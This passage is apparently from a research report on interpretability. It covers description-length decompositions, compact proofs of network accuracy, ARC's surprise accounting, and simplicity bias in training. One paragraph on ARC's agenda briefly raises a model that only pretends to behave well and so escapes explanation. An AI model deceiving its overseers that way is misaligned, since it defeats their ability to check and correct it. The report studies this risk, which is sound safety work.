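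A mechanism may need several subcomponents in different matrices, so the paper adds a step that groups them by minimising description length. α returns here to set the balance between the number of components and their complexity. The first version of the procedure picked α from a threshold for how often subcomponents are active together. This reverses the calculation above, because the researcher first decides what should count as one mechanism, and the description length depends on that decision.

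The researchers tried few values of α, and they rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without them. The procedure is also limited to subcomponents that are active on the same token. In the copying task above, the two halves of one step act on different tokens, so the procedure could miss the connection between them.

Grouping subcomponents into components changes which ablations must leave the network's output unchanged. The output must stay the same when one of two separate subcomponents is off and the other on, but subcomponents in the same component are only ever ablated together and by the same amount. The training treated all subcomponents as separate, which may have been stricter than necessary and ruled out some shorter descriptions.

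### How faithful a short description has to be

The decomposition withstands a brief search for damaging ablations but not a long one. The table gives the divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, where 0 means they are identical.

| Steps of the search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability could not exceed 10.8 if the unit is nats, or 15.6 if it is bits. So after 160 steps the ablated model is confidently wrong, even though the decomposition had marked every ablated part as unimportant. Adversarial training made such ablations harder to find but did not eliminate them.

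The paper argues that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. Suppose 1,000 unused mechanisms each push the output up or down by 0.01, half in each direction and unrelated to one another. In a typical mixture the pushes nearly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3. A search that switches off all the downward pushes leaves a total of 5. Robustness against such a search would require listing all 1,000 mechanisms as active, so the description would no longer be short.

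It is unclear how much of the failure in the table comes from such noise. The search had to use the same ablations for all 128 texts in its test batch, to keep it from exploiting the noise in any single text. This suggests that at least some of the faults are systematic, and the researchers think much better robustness is achievable.

Robustness matters because researchers want to combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains how the model closes a bracket, and another explains how it chooses a pronoun. A model that keeps both sets should still do both tasks. But if components that are "unimportant" for brackets can disrupt the closing of brackets, two explanations that are each correct alone may fail when combined. The paper does not fully answer how much robustness this requires. It suggests considering which ablations people are likely to make, such as removing everything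 the model uses only for biology, and checking that the decomposition is robust to them.

On this view, a short description that leaves out the unused mechanisms is only "mostly" faithful. The researchers accept the loss because the description is much shorter and still predicts nearly every case they care about. This trade-off is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, and it is pragmatist in that the purpose determines how much error is acceptable. The decomposition therefore can't support the claim that the parts it leaves out do nothing.

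### Which description should be short

A short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats low rank and infrequent use as proxies for computational simplicity. It gives no reason to think they are the best proxies, and says that no general measure of computational simplicity exists yet.

Rank can overstate or understate how complex a component is. Copying ten numbers unchanged is about as simple as a computation can be, but the matrix that does it has rank ten, so it adds ten times α to the description length. A rank-one component can send a single number to thousands of neurons, each of which begins to respond at a different value. Together, these neurons can produce a curve with thousands of bends, but the component adds no more to the description length than one that sends the number to a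 single neuron.

Most of the complexity in the second case arises where the neurons apply their activation function to their summed input, a step the decomposition doesn't describe. Early checks suggest that subcomponents interact there in simpler ways than they might have, but the researchers call this far from definitive. Their diagrams of the model's behaviour show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text but don't give the function that connects them, so a reader couldn't work out the model's answer from a diagram without running the original model.

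## Scoring explanations by proof length and by remaining surprise

An explanation of a network should save some of the work of running it. Someone who knows how a network adds two numbers should be able to show that it adds correctly without trying every pair. Two ways of scoring explanations build on this idea. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy, and is scored by how much computation it takes to check and how much accuracy it guarantees. Surprise accounting measures, in bits, how surprising the coincidences an explanation points out are, and adds the surprise that remains once they are known.

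### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to write a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number. They prove that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. That argument and the record of the program's run together prove that the network is at least that accurate. They measure the combined proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and its tightness by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

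Two proofs about a network's accuracy need no explanation of how the network works. Brute force runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. The trivial proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%, so it takes no computation but gives an uninformative bound. An explanation is useful if it gives a tighter bound than other proofs of the same length, or the same bound with less computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the amount of computation as a measure of simplicity. This measure differs from description length because it depends on how easy an explanation is to check and hardly at all on how long it takes to state.

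A proof also has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts could do. The network described earlier outputs "A or B", where A and B both copy the input *X*. The circuit containing only A always gives the right output if B is set to zero. But if a proof leaves B out, it has to allow for B having either value. When *X* is 1, A guarantees the right output. When *X* is 0, B might be 1 and make the output wrong, so the proof guarantees only 50% accuracy. An explanation that covers both nodes guarantees 100%. Compact proofs therefore don't reward a small circuit for leaving out parts that could matter.

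### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and no separate layer of neurons. The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of the input numbers. If the network is correct when the largest number and the last number appear with any single other value, it is also correct when they appear with a mix of other values. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

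Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. For example, the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on which number comes last. Such a proof can therefore replace the table of attention scores with its strongest rank-one component, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. It can also group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

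| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Trivial | 0 | 0% |

The cubic proof's guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker, and the proof takes about four million times less work, so even a partial explanation can be very useful. The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less. The method doesn't specify how many operations a percentage point is worth, so it can rank two proofs only if one is at least as good on both the guarantee and the amount of work. It therefore can't rank the cubic proof against the sub-cubic ones.

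Gross and colleagues also compared different networks using the same kind of proof, which keeps the length roughly fixed. Bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single rank-one piece, so a tight bound is some evidence that an explanation is faithful. However, even for the proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness. They report that the proofs did not lead them to any qualitatively new insight into these networks.

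### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is noise. Trained weights never match a tidy explanation exactly, and the differences often have no pattern that anyone can describe. These differences mostly cancel out in practice, but we can't assume that in a proof.

This quickly becomes a problem for the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. Replacing the product with a rank-one matrix causes little error. Replacing each of the four matrices with a rank-one matrix would shorten the proof, but the error bound must then allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

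Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a bound for a network with many layers in which

error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer has *K* = 2 and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer and 10.23 after ten. The true error might still be close to 0.01.

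Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, someone could understand a mechanism well and still be unable to prove much about the network. Failing to prove a good bound would then be only weak evidence against an explanation, even though proving one is strong evidence for it.

Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand. The crosscoder paper tries to remove it with a general method for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of active features. On a small story-writing model, the method produced useful bounds for individual layers of neurons but not for the whole model.

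Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. The strongest feature's average share of the total effect on a neuron rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. These crosscoders are easier to prove things about, but the penalty favors descriptions that separate features, so the result doesn't show that the model itself keeps them separate.

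### Two accounts of one kind of network

Proofs have been most useful in a dispute over networks that learned to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging items, and five items have 120 of them. Each network receives two permutations and has to output the one permutation equivalent to doing one after the other, an operation called multiplication in the group *S*₅. There are only 14,400 possible input pairs, and the networks have one hidden layer, so this should be an easy case.

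Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. Each permutation has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. Its neurons multiply them.
3. For each of the 120 possible answers, it undoes that answer and scores how close the result is to leaving everything in place.

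For the main set of matrices, the score is the number of items that end up where they started, minus 1. The right answer returns all five items to their starting places, so it gets the top score of 4. This score and another based on whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The input and output weights also contained little besides the matrices the explanation required.

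Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number marking a permutation as odd or even. They concluded that neurons test where items end up. For example, a neuron might test whether item 5 ends up in place 1 after two permutations. The first permutation moves item 5 to some place, and the second moves the contents of some place to place 1. Item 5 ends up in place 1 only if these two places are the same.

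The neuron can check this by adding two numbers. For intermediate places 1 to 5, one permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the other contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. If the places match, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays at zero. If one contributes 4 and the other −2, the total is 2, so the neuron fires, which means item 5 is not in place 1. A total of −2 means the same thing, but the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Knowing which of the 25 pairs of item and place hold is enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

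A set such as "all permutations that put item 5 in place 1" is called a coset. Stander and colleagues found that nearly every neuron responded almost identically to all the permutations in some coset. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern from 128 networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the networks' outputs. The number of items that a possible answer puts in the same place as the true answer is the matrix score plus 1, so the outputs can match the matrix account even if no neuron multiplies a matrix.

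Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering the networks. As they expected, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it intact. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the tests on networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. Since 53 is prime, this task has no useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset method. Every result still went in the same direction as in the original tests. Passing the tests therefore did little to support the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

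### Settling the dispute by proof

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that both teams had missed. Each network stores small sets of directions, such as five evenly spaced directions in a four-dimensional space, and every permutation only rearranges the directions within a set. A set of five has 25 ordered pairs of directions, and each pair has its own neurons. Neurons that use the same matrices also measure their inputs along one common direction.

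If a network followed this pattern exactly, the right answer would lead by the same margin on all 14,400 input pairs, so checking one pair would be enough. A real network follows it only approximately, so the proof uses an idealised network built from the explanation and bounds how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the right answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than that bound, the real network must be right.

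Wu and colleagues applied this proof to 100 trained networks and built a similar one from the coset account. In the matrix account, the step in which the neurons multiply matrices remains a black box. They report that they couldn't get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues' account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
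| Wu and colleagues' account, the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% |

The new proof beat the coset proof on accuracy, because only the new proof guaranteed anything. The compute needed for both grows with the square of the number of permutations, so brevity mattered only in the comparison with brute force. The compute for brute force grows with the cube, and it took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 for the new proof.

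The winning account is also the most detailed of the three. Wu and colleagues prove that, for one neuron's response to one input, their description is equivalent to the earlier teams' observations combined. It also adds facts about how the neurons fit together. Choosing the shorter of the two earlier accounts would have meant choosing an incomplete one.

The new account also explains why networks learn one of two sets of matrices for *S*₅ much more often than the other, even though the two are the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common set needs only five directions, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten directions and at least 100 neurons.

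The guarantees average 50.4%, but they are close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the proofs failed lacked some pairs of directions or measured their inputs along more than one direction. The 91.7% figure excludes such networks. Because the failed proofs prompted the search for these exceptions, the figure shows how well the account works where it applies but doesn't test it independently. The failures did, however, lead the researchers to networks they had wrongly thought they understood.

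The coset account's idealised networks favoured the right answers, but the account scored 0% because the allowance for differences from the real networks was larger than the margin by which they did so. The score therefore doesn't refute the account. Wu and colleagues accept that their coset proof may have been looser than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof always involves some judgement.

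### A case where the cheaper proof won

Length mattered more in work on networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described the signals entering and leaving the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turned the incoming signals into the outgoing ones. They could confirm their account of the layer only by running the layer on every possible pair of numbers.

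Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and adding the rectangles approximates the area under the whole curve. For inputs *a* and *b*, a possible answer *c* and a frequency *k*, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

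taken from −π to π, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is largest when *c* is the right answer.

With this explanation, checking the layer takes much less computation, and the amount grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The error in the approximation depends on how evenly the rectangles cover the curve, which a program can determine from the weights without running the network on all the inputs. The earlier description was accurate but incomplete, and the improvement came from replacing its long list of cases with a reason. However, the guarantee is looser than a full check would give. Yip and colleagues call a bound meaningful if the possible error is smaller than the quantity the neurons are estimating, which is a lenient standard.

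### Counting the surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, supported the work on compact proofs but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which treat parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and which give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. For example, one can treat the digits of π as random and estimate that one in ten is a 0, then revise the estimate if someone finds a pattern. ARC applied this approach to the network that finds the largest of four numbers, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

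An estimate can't be scored by the length of its proof, so in 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences identified in the explanation, and the second measures how unexpected the behaviour still is to someone who knows about them. The two terms roughly correspond to proof length and tightness, but both are in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total is better.

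ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven gates, use all eight inputs and produce one value. A final gate combines the two values. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

ARC measures the circuit's surprise against a reference class, a set of possible circuits with a probability for each. Here, each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and each wire into a gate has a NOT on it with probability 1/2.

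**With no explanation**, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 0 bits of proof length plus 256 bits of remaining surprise, or 256 bits.

**The final gate is OR.** It could have been AND, so stating this takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

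**The NOTs also follow a pattern.** Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Where the circuit's inputs enter, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT. Everywhere else, including at the final gate, both wires have one or neither does. Stating this for all 15 pairs takes another 15 bits. The pattern implies that the two values reaching the final gate tend to differ, with a correlation of −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125 and brings the total to 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

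**The gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever the top half has AND, the bottom half has OR, and vice versa. Stating this adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. It shows that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top, just as "(not A) or (not B)" is true exactly when "A and B" is false. One half is therefore always true, which is enough for the OR gate joining them to output true. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

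ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating it to make the bottom half, and joining the two with OR. The 23 bits account for all the structure this procedure added, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

In the third step, pointing out the NOTs takes 15 bits and saves only 15.08, so the total would have gone up if the circuit had been tested on 250 inputs instead of 256. Someone who accepted only clear improvements might have stopped at the final OR gate and never reached the full explanation, even though half of it was already visible.

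### Why ordinary MDL would miss the mechanism

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length (MDL), but they are used to answer different questions. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, MDL selects the shortest hypothesis that reproduces them, which is "always output TRUE", or "*x*₁ or not *x*₁" if the hypothesis has to use gates. Either describes the behaviour perfectly in a few bits, but like any code for outputs alone, neither describes how this circuit works.

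In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and an explanation must show why it behaves as it does. "It always outputs TRUE" doesn't qualify, because it only states the fact to be explained.

MDL can find the mechanism if the data are the gates. In ARC's reference class, describing the circuit takes 45 bits: 15 for the gates and 30 for whether each wire has a NOT. Someone who knows the full pattern needs to describe only the top half and one choice at the final gate, which takes 22 bits. That is 23 bits fewer, which equals the surprise of the full explanation. The pattern shortens the description because few random circuits have it.

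### When a lookup table is the best explanation

A lookup table lists what a network does in each case, but not why. Under surprise accounting, it counts as an explanation only if nothing better exists.

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 256 yes/no questions, and someone chose those answers by tossing coins. A table of the answers takes 256 bits to state and leaves no surprise, while giving no explanation takes 0 bits and leaves 256 bits of surprise. Both total 256 bits, and no other explanation can be expected to do better because the answers have no pattern. The most informative explanation of why the network gives a particular answer is that it memorised that answer.

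Now suppose the network computes half of its answers with a rule, and identifying that rule in its weights takes 20 bits. The best explanation states the rule and lists the other 128 answers, which takes 148 bits in total. A table of all 256 answers would be just as accurate, but it would be 108 bits longer and wouldn't show that half of the answers have a common cause.

This seems a sensible way to treat memorisation. It accepts a long explanation when no shorter one would work, whereas a fixed limit on length would force researchers to invent a pattern or leave facts out. But it can show only that a table is the best explanation anyone has found, because it can't distinguish a pattern nobody has noticed from no pattern.

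### The choice of reference class

The main objection is that the number of bits depends on the reference class, and nothing about the circuit determines which reference class to use. Specifying the final OR gate took 1 bit because ARC considered only AND and OR gates. It would have taken 4 bits if the gate could equally well have been any of the 16 possible functions of two yes/no inputs.

A small change can even reverse a ranking. Suppose NOTs are rarer, so that each wire has a 25% chance of having one. Two partner wires then differ with probability 37.5% and match with probability 62.5%. The pattern of NOTs requires eight pairs to differ and seven to match, which now takes about 16.1 bits instead of 15.

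| Explanation | Total if half of wires have a NOT | Total if a quarter do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 107.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOTs | 107.17 | 108.24 |
| Full pattern | 23 | 24.07 |

When NOTs are rarer, including the pattern of NOTs no longer reduces surprise enough to justify the added proof length, so the explanation that ignores it ranks higher. The full pattern ranks first by a wide margin in both cases. Large differences in surprise can therefore hold up when the reference class changes, but small ones shouldn't decide between explanations. The choice of reference class could matter far more for a language model, because a circuit has an obvious list of possible parts, while it is much less clear what a random alternative to a language model's weights would look like.

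ARC's researchers accepted the objection when readers asked in 2024 about the surprise assigned to the OR gate. They replied that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and that this was one obstacle to making the method precise. They wanted to allow explanations that use several reference classes, or even subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact set of probabilities. They were preparing a paper on the subject but said the core problem remained unsolved.

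ARC has since changed its approach, which affects the problem but doesn't remove it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, argues that any such method has to decide which facts need no explanation. For example, the method can accept it as a fact about the world that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to" as a basic fact, an explanation could fail to show that the model was only pretending.

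In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that the group now aims to explain everything a network computes, and to accept basic facts only about the data the network receives from outside. It prefers these facts to be simple, to stop an explanation from assuming what it ought to explain. "Obama follows Barack" is short, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the preference for simplicity counts heavily against assuming it.

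According to the same reply, ARC no longer expects the explanation as a whole to be short. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation that also has roughly a trillion parameters. It would be useful because it would let a computer answer typical questions about the network efficiently, and more computation would handle the details that have no pattern.

A later account by a member of ARC describes a method that estimates the average output of certain simple networks more efficiently than running them on random inputs. The method works when the weights are random, but trained networks have structure. ARC's best guess is that compression can describe this structure, using ideas such as sophistication. Roughly, an object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. For ARC's circuit, a natural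 set is all circuits whose bottom half negates the top.

This would give researchers a way to look for a suitable reference class instead of assuming one. The answer would still depend somewhat on the programming language, as all such lengths do. The idea is also at an early stage. According to the same account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of a network or other computation with this kind of structure.

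## What training produces: simple functions, but simple mechanisms?

A prior that favours short explanations is accurate only if training tends to produce networks that have short explanations. Much of the evidence cited for this is about the function a network computes, meaning its table of inputs and outputs, rather than the mechanism inside. A network could compute a simple function in a complicated way, for example by memorising every answer, so trained networks could all compute simple functions without having simple mechanisms.

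### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a bias towards simple functions in untrained networks. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

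Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The frequencies closely followed a rule under which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the second and third most common appear half and a third as often as the first, and so on. If the rule holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws are enough to test the rule only for the most common functions, so most of that range is an extrapolation.

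To measure a function's complexity, the researchers wrote its 128 answers in a fixed order and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the methods that compress zip files. It counts the new patterns that appear along the string, so a string of 128 zeros scores very low and the results of 128 coin tosses score high. Every function that appeared often had low complexity. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest logical formula and with measures of how easily its output changes when an input changes.

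The theory behind this result uses the link between codes and probabilities. If a simple procedure turns random weights into functions, anyone who knows the procedure can describe a very probable function in few bits. The argument implies that any function that is much more probable than most others will be simple, but it doesn't prove that such functions exist.

A function's probability here is the share of weight settings that compute it, so a common function is one that many different settings compute. Those settings may all implement one mechanism, with room for small changes, or they may implement many different mechanisms. The experiment recorded only outputs, so its results can't show which is the case.

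### How strong the bias has to be

Random and trained networks might share this bias even if it isn't why trained networks do well on new inputs. To test whether it is, Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed the strength of the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They varied the spread of the random starting weights in ten-layer networks whose neurons apply an S-shaped curve called tanh. With a large spread, the networks enter what physicists call a chaotic regime, and their bias towards simple functions weakens.

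The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for target functions of different complexity. Networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors on the new inputs than networks with a spread of 8 when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A method that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

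The networks with a spread of 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable in them as the average function. But this bias did not outweigh the number of complex functions. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with a complexity of 120 bits as with 20 bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the larger number and the lower probability cancel, so the two groups are equally likely overall. If each extra bit divides the probability by 1.87, the 120-bit group is about 1,000 times as likely as the 20-bit group. Networks with a spread of 1 were close to the point where the two effects cancel.

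A random network is much more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one, but it is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. The training data therefore mostly determine how complex the learned function is. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random training examples. Mingard and colleagues combined such probabilities with the bias they had measured in random networks, and closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned.

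The bias can also be too strong. With a spread of 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, so it was wrong on some inputs. With a spread of 8, it was typically more complex than the target.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks too large for the full calculation, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Errors increased with the spread of the weights and the number of layers. They also say that training itself can add useful biases, and that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases other than this one. Louis, a co-author, writes in a University of Oxford article that the findings are too broad to fully explain why some network designs beat others on particular data.

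All of this supports a prior over functions. That prior can't distinguish between the one-sided and overlap accounts of the five-neuron network, because both have the same table of outputs and therefore the same Lempel-Ziv complexity.

### How much freedom the weights have

A measure called the local learning coefficient depends on a network's weights as well as its outputs. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Starting from the trained weights, consider all the nearby settings whose loss (average error) is at most *ε* higher. As *ε* gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

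*ε*^λ,

and λ is the local learning coefficient. A low coefficient means that the region shrinks slowly, so many combinations of weights remain almost as good as the trained ones.

Two small examples show how it works. Each network has two weights, and its loss is lowest when it equals zero.

| Loss | Shape of the region with loss below *ε* | λ | Bits needed to land in it when *ε* = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
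| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | A disc | 1 | about 10 |
| *w*₁² | A strip, because *w*₂ has no effect | ½ | about 5 |

Ignoring constants, the bits are the Occam factor from earlier in the report, applied to all the weights at once. In a well-behaved statistical model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2, which gives the same penalty as BIC. In neural networks, λ is lower because many changes to the weights have little effect.

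Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient λ to minimum description length. They prove that there is a two-part code about λ log *n* longer than the best possible code for *n* examples. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their source exactly. The code gives short descriptions to hypotheses that occupy a large volume of weight settings. The network's architecture therefore largely determines the code, which makes it less arbitrary than one a researcher designs by hand.

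The theory also suggests that a network with a higher coefficient should need more precise weights. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints saved throughout training. They rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely, and recorded the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since in the usual units a rise of 0.5 means giving the correct next token about 40% less probability on a typical prediction. Other tolerances gave similar results. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient, and the linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation in the checkpoints it covered.

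The coefficient rose during training, so these models became harder to compress as they learned, as one would expect if they were storing more information about language. This counts against the idea that training steadily simplifies a network. However, nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, and Urdshals and colleagues say that their estimates depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

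### One path or two

The coefficient is closer to a measure of mechanisms than Lempel-Ziv complexity is, but it doesn't count the parts a network uses. Suppose a network has to copy a number from its input to its output through two parallel paths, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The copy is exact when the weights add up to 1, and the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)². The network could use only one path, with weights of 1 and 0, or share the work, with weights of ½ and ½. Both settings have the same coefficient, ½, because in each case the network can increase one weight and reduce the other by the same amount without changing the loss.

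Counting active paths favors the explanation with one path, but only two of the settings that work use a single path. The rest use both, and ordinary training would usually produce a network that does too. Each training step changes the two weights by the same amount, so if both start near zero, both end near ½. A standard penalty on the squared size of the weights also favors this solution, since ½² + ½² is less than 1² + 0².

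This example shows how a network can compute the simplest possible function and still use more parts than necessary. Large networks may behave differently from this toy example. But it gives a reason to doubt that a bias towards simple functions carries over to mechanisms with few parts, since a function can be common partly because there are many ways to divide its computation among parts.

### Networks that ought to count

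Formal languages make a good test of what training produces because researchers can write down a correct mechanism in advance. The language *aⁿbⁿ* consists of strings with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *aaabbb*. A network can recognise it by adding 1 for every *a*, subtracting 1 for every *b*, and checking that the total ends at zero.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built such a counter by hand in an LSTM, a type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. They then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and chose the one that did best on validation strings. It was trained on strings with up to 21 *a*s and worked perfectly up to 72. At 73 it began to accept strings with one *b* missing. They found a counter in its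 memory, but it was imprecise and drifted slightly below zero. On strings with up to 1,500 *a*s, the trained network's accuracy was 77.3%, while the hand-built network's was 100%.

Training had failed to find the correct network, but that was not the only problem. Lan and colleagues scored both networks under several objectives, where lower is better, and took the lowest score they found near each network.

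| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With a penalty on the size of the weights | 250 | 16.7 |
| With a penalty on the squared size of the weights | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only minimum description length gives the correct network the better score. That network was built by hand and contains weights as large as 254, which keep its counter from drifting. The size penalties count such weights as very complex, although they are whole numbers that take few bits to write. Prediction error alone doesn't favour the correct network either. Another network, trained without stopping early, had a slightly lower error than the correct one on the training strings, 0.357, but a test accuracy of only 65%.

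There are two reasons for caution. The hand-built network may not be the shortest correct one, because Lan and colleagues could check only a small part of the space of possible networks. They also wrote each trained weight as a fraction with a denominator of up to 1,000, and coarser rounding might have shortened the trained network without changing its behaviour much.

Abudy and colleagues, who ran the matched-parentheses experiment described earlier, ran similar tests on six languages. For three of them, they started ordinary training from a correct network to see whether training would preserve it. For *aⁿbⁿ* with no penalty on the weights, the gap from the best possible test score rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the network's approximate description length grew from 274 bits to 5,524. Much of that increase may come from extra digits in the weights of a network that still works by counting,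 but ordinary training did not keep the description short.

A search using an objective based on description length left the correct networks unchanged or shortened them, but the shortened networks weren't always exactly correct. For strings that mix two kinds of bracket, the search cut the network by 252 bits, from 579 to 327, and added about 9 bits of error on the training data. The network's test score ended 2% worse than the best possible. With about 29 times as much data and the same rate of error, the correct network would have had the shorter total description. For a small fragment of English, the selected network gave a probability of zero to at least one correct next word.

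These searches used random mutation and selection, because ordinary training can't minimise a description length that changes in jumps. The networks were also tiny. The results show that training can favour networks with short descriptions if the objective penalises length, but they don't show that anyone can yet do this for a large model.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Mingard and colleagues, whose networks did well on simple functions without any special objective. Mingard and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same set of 128 combinations as the training inputs, while Lan and colleagues tested strings up to 70 times as long as any in training. A slightly leaky counter and an exact one agree on short strings, so a bias strong enough to produce something close to a counter may not be enough to produce an exact one.

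### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

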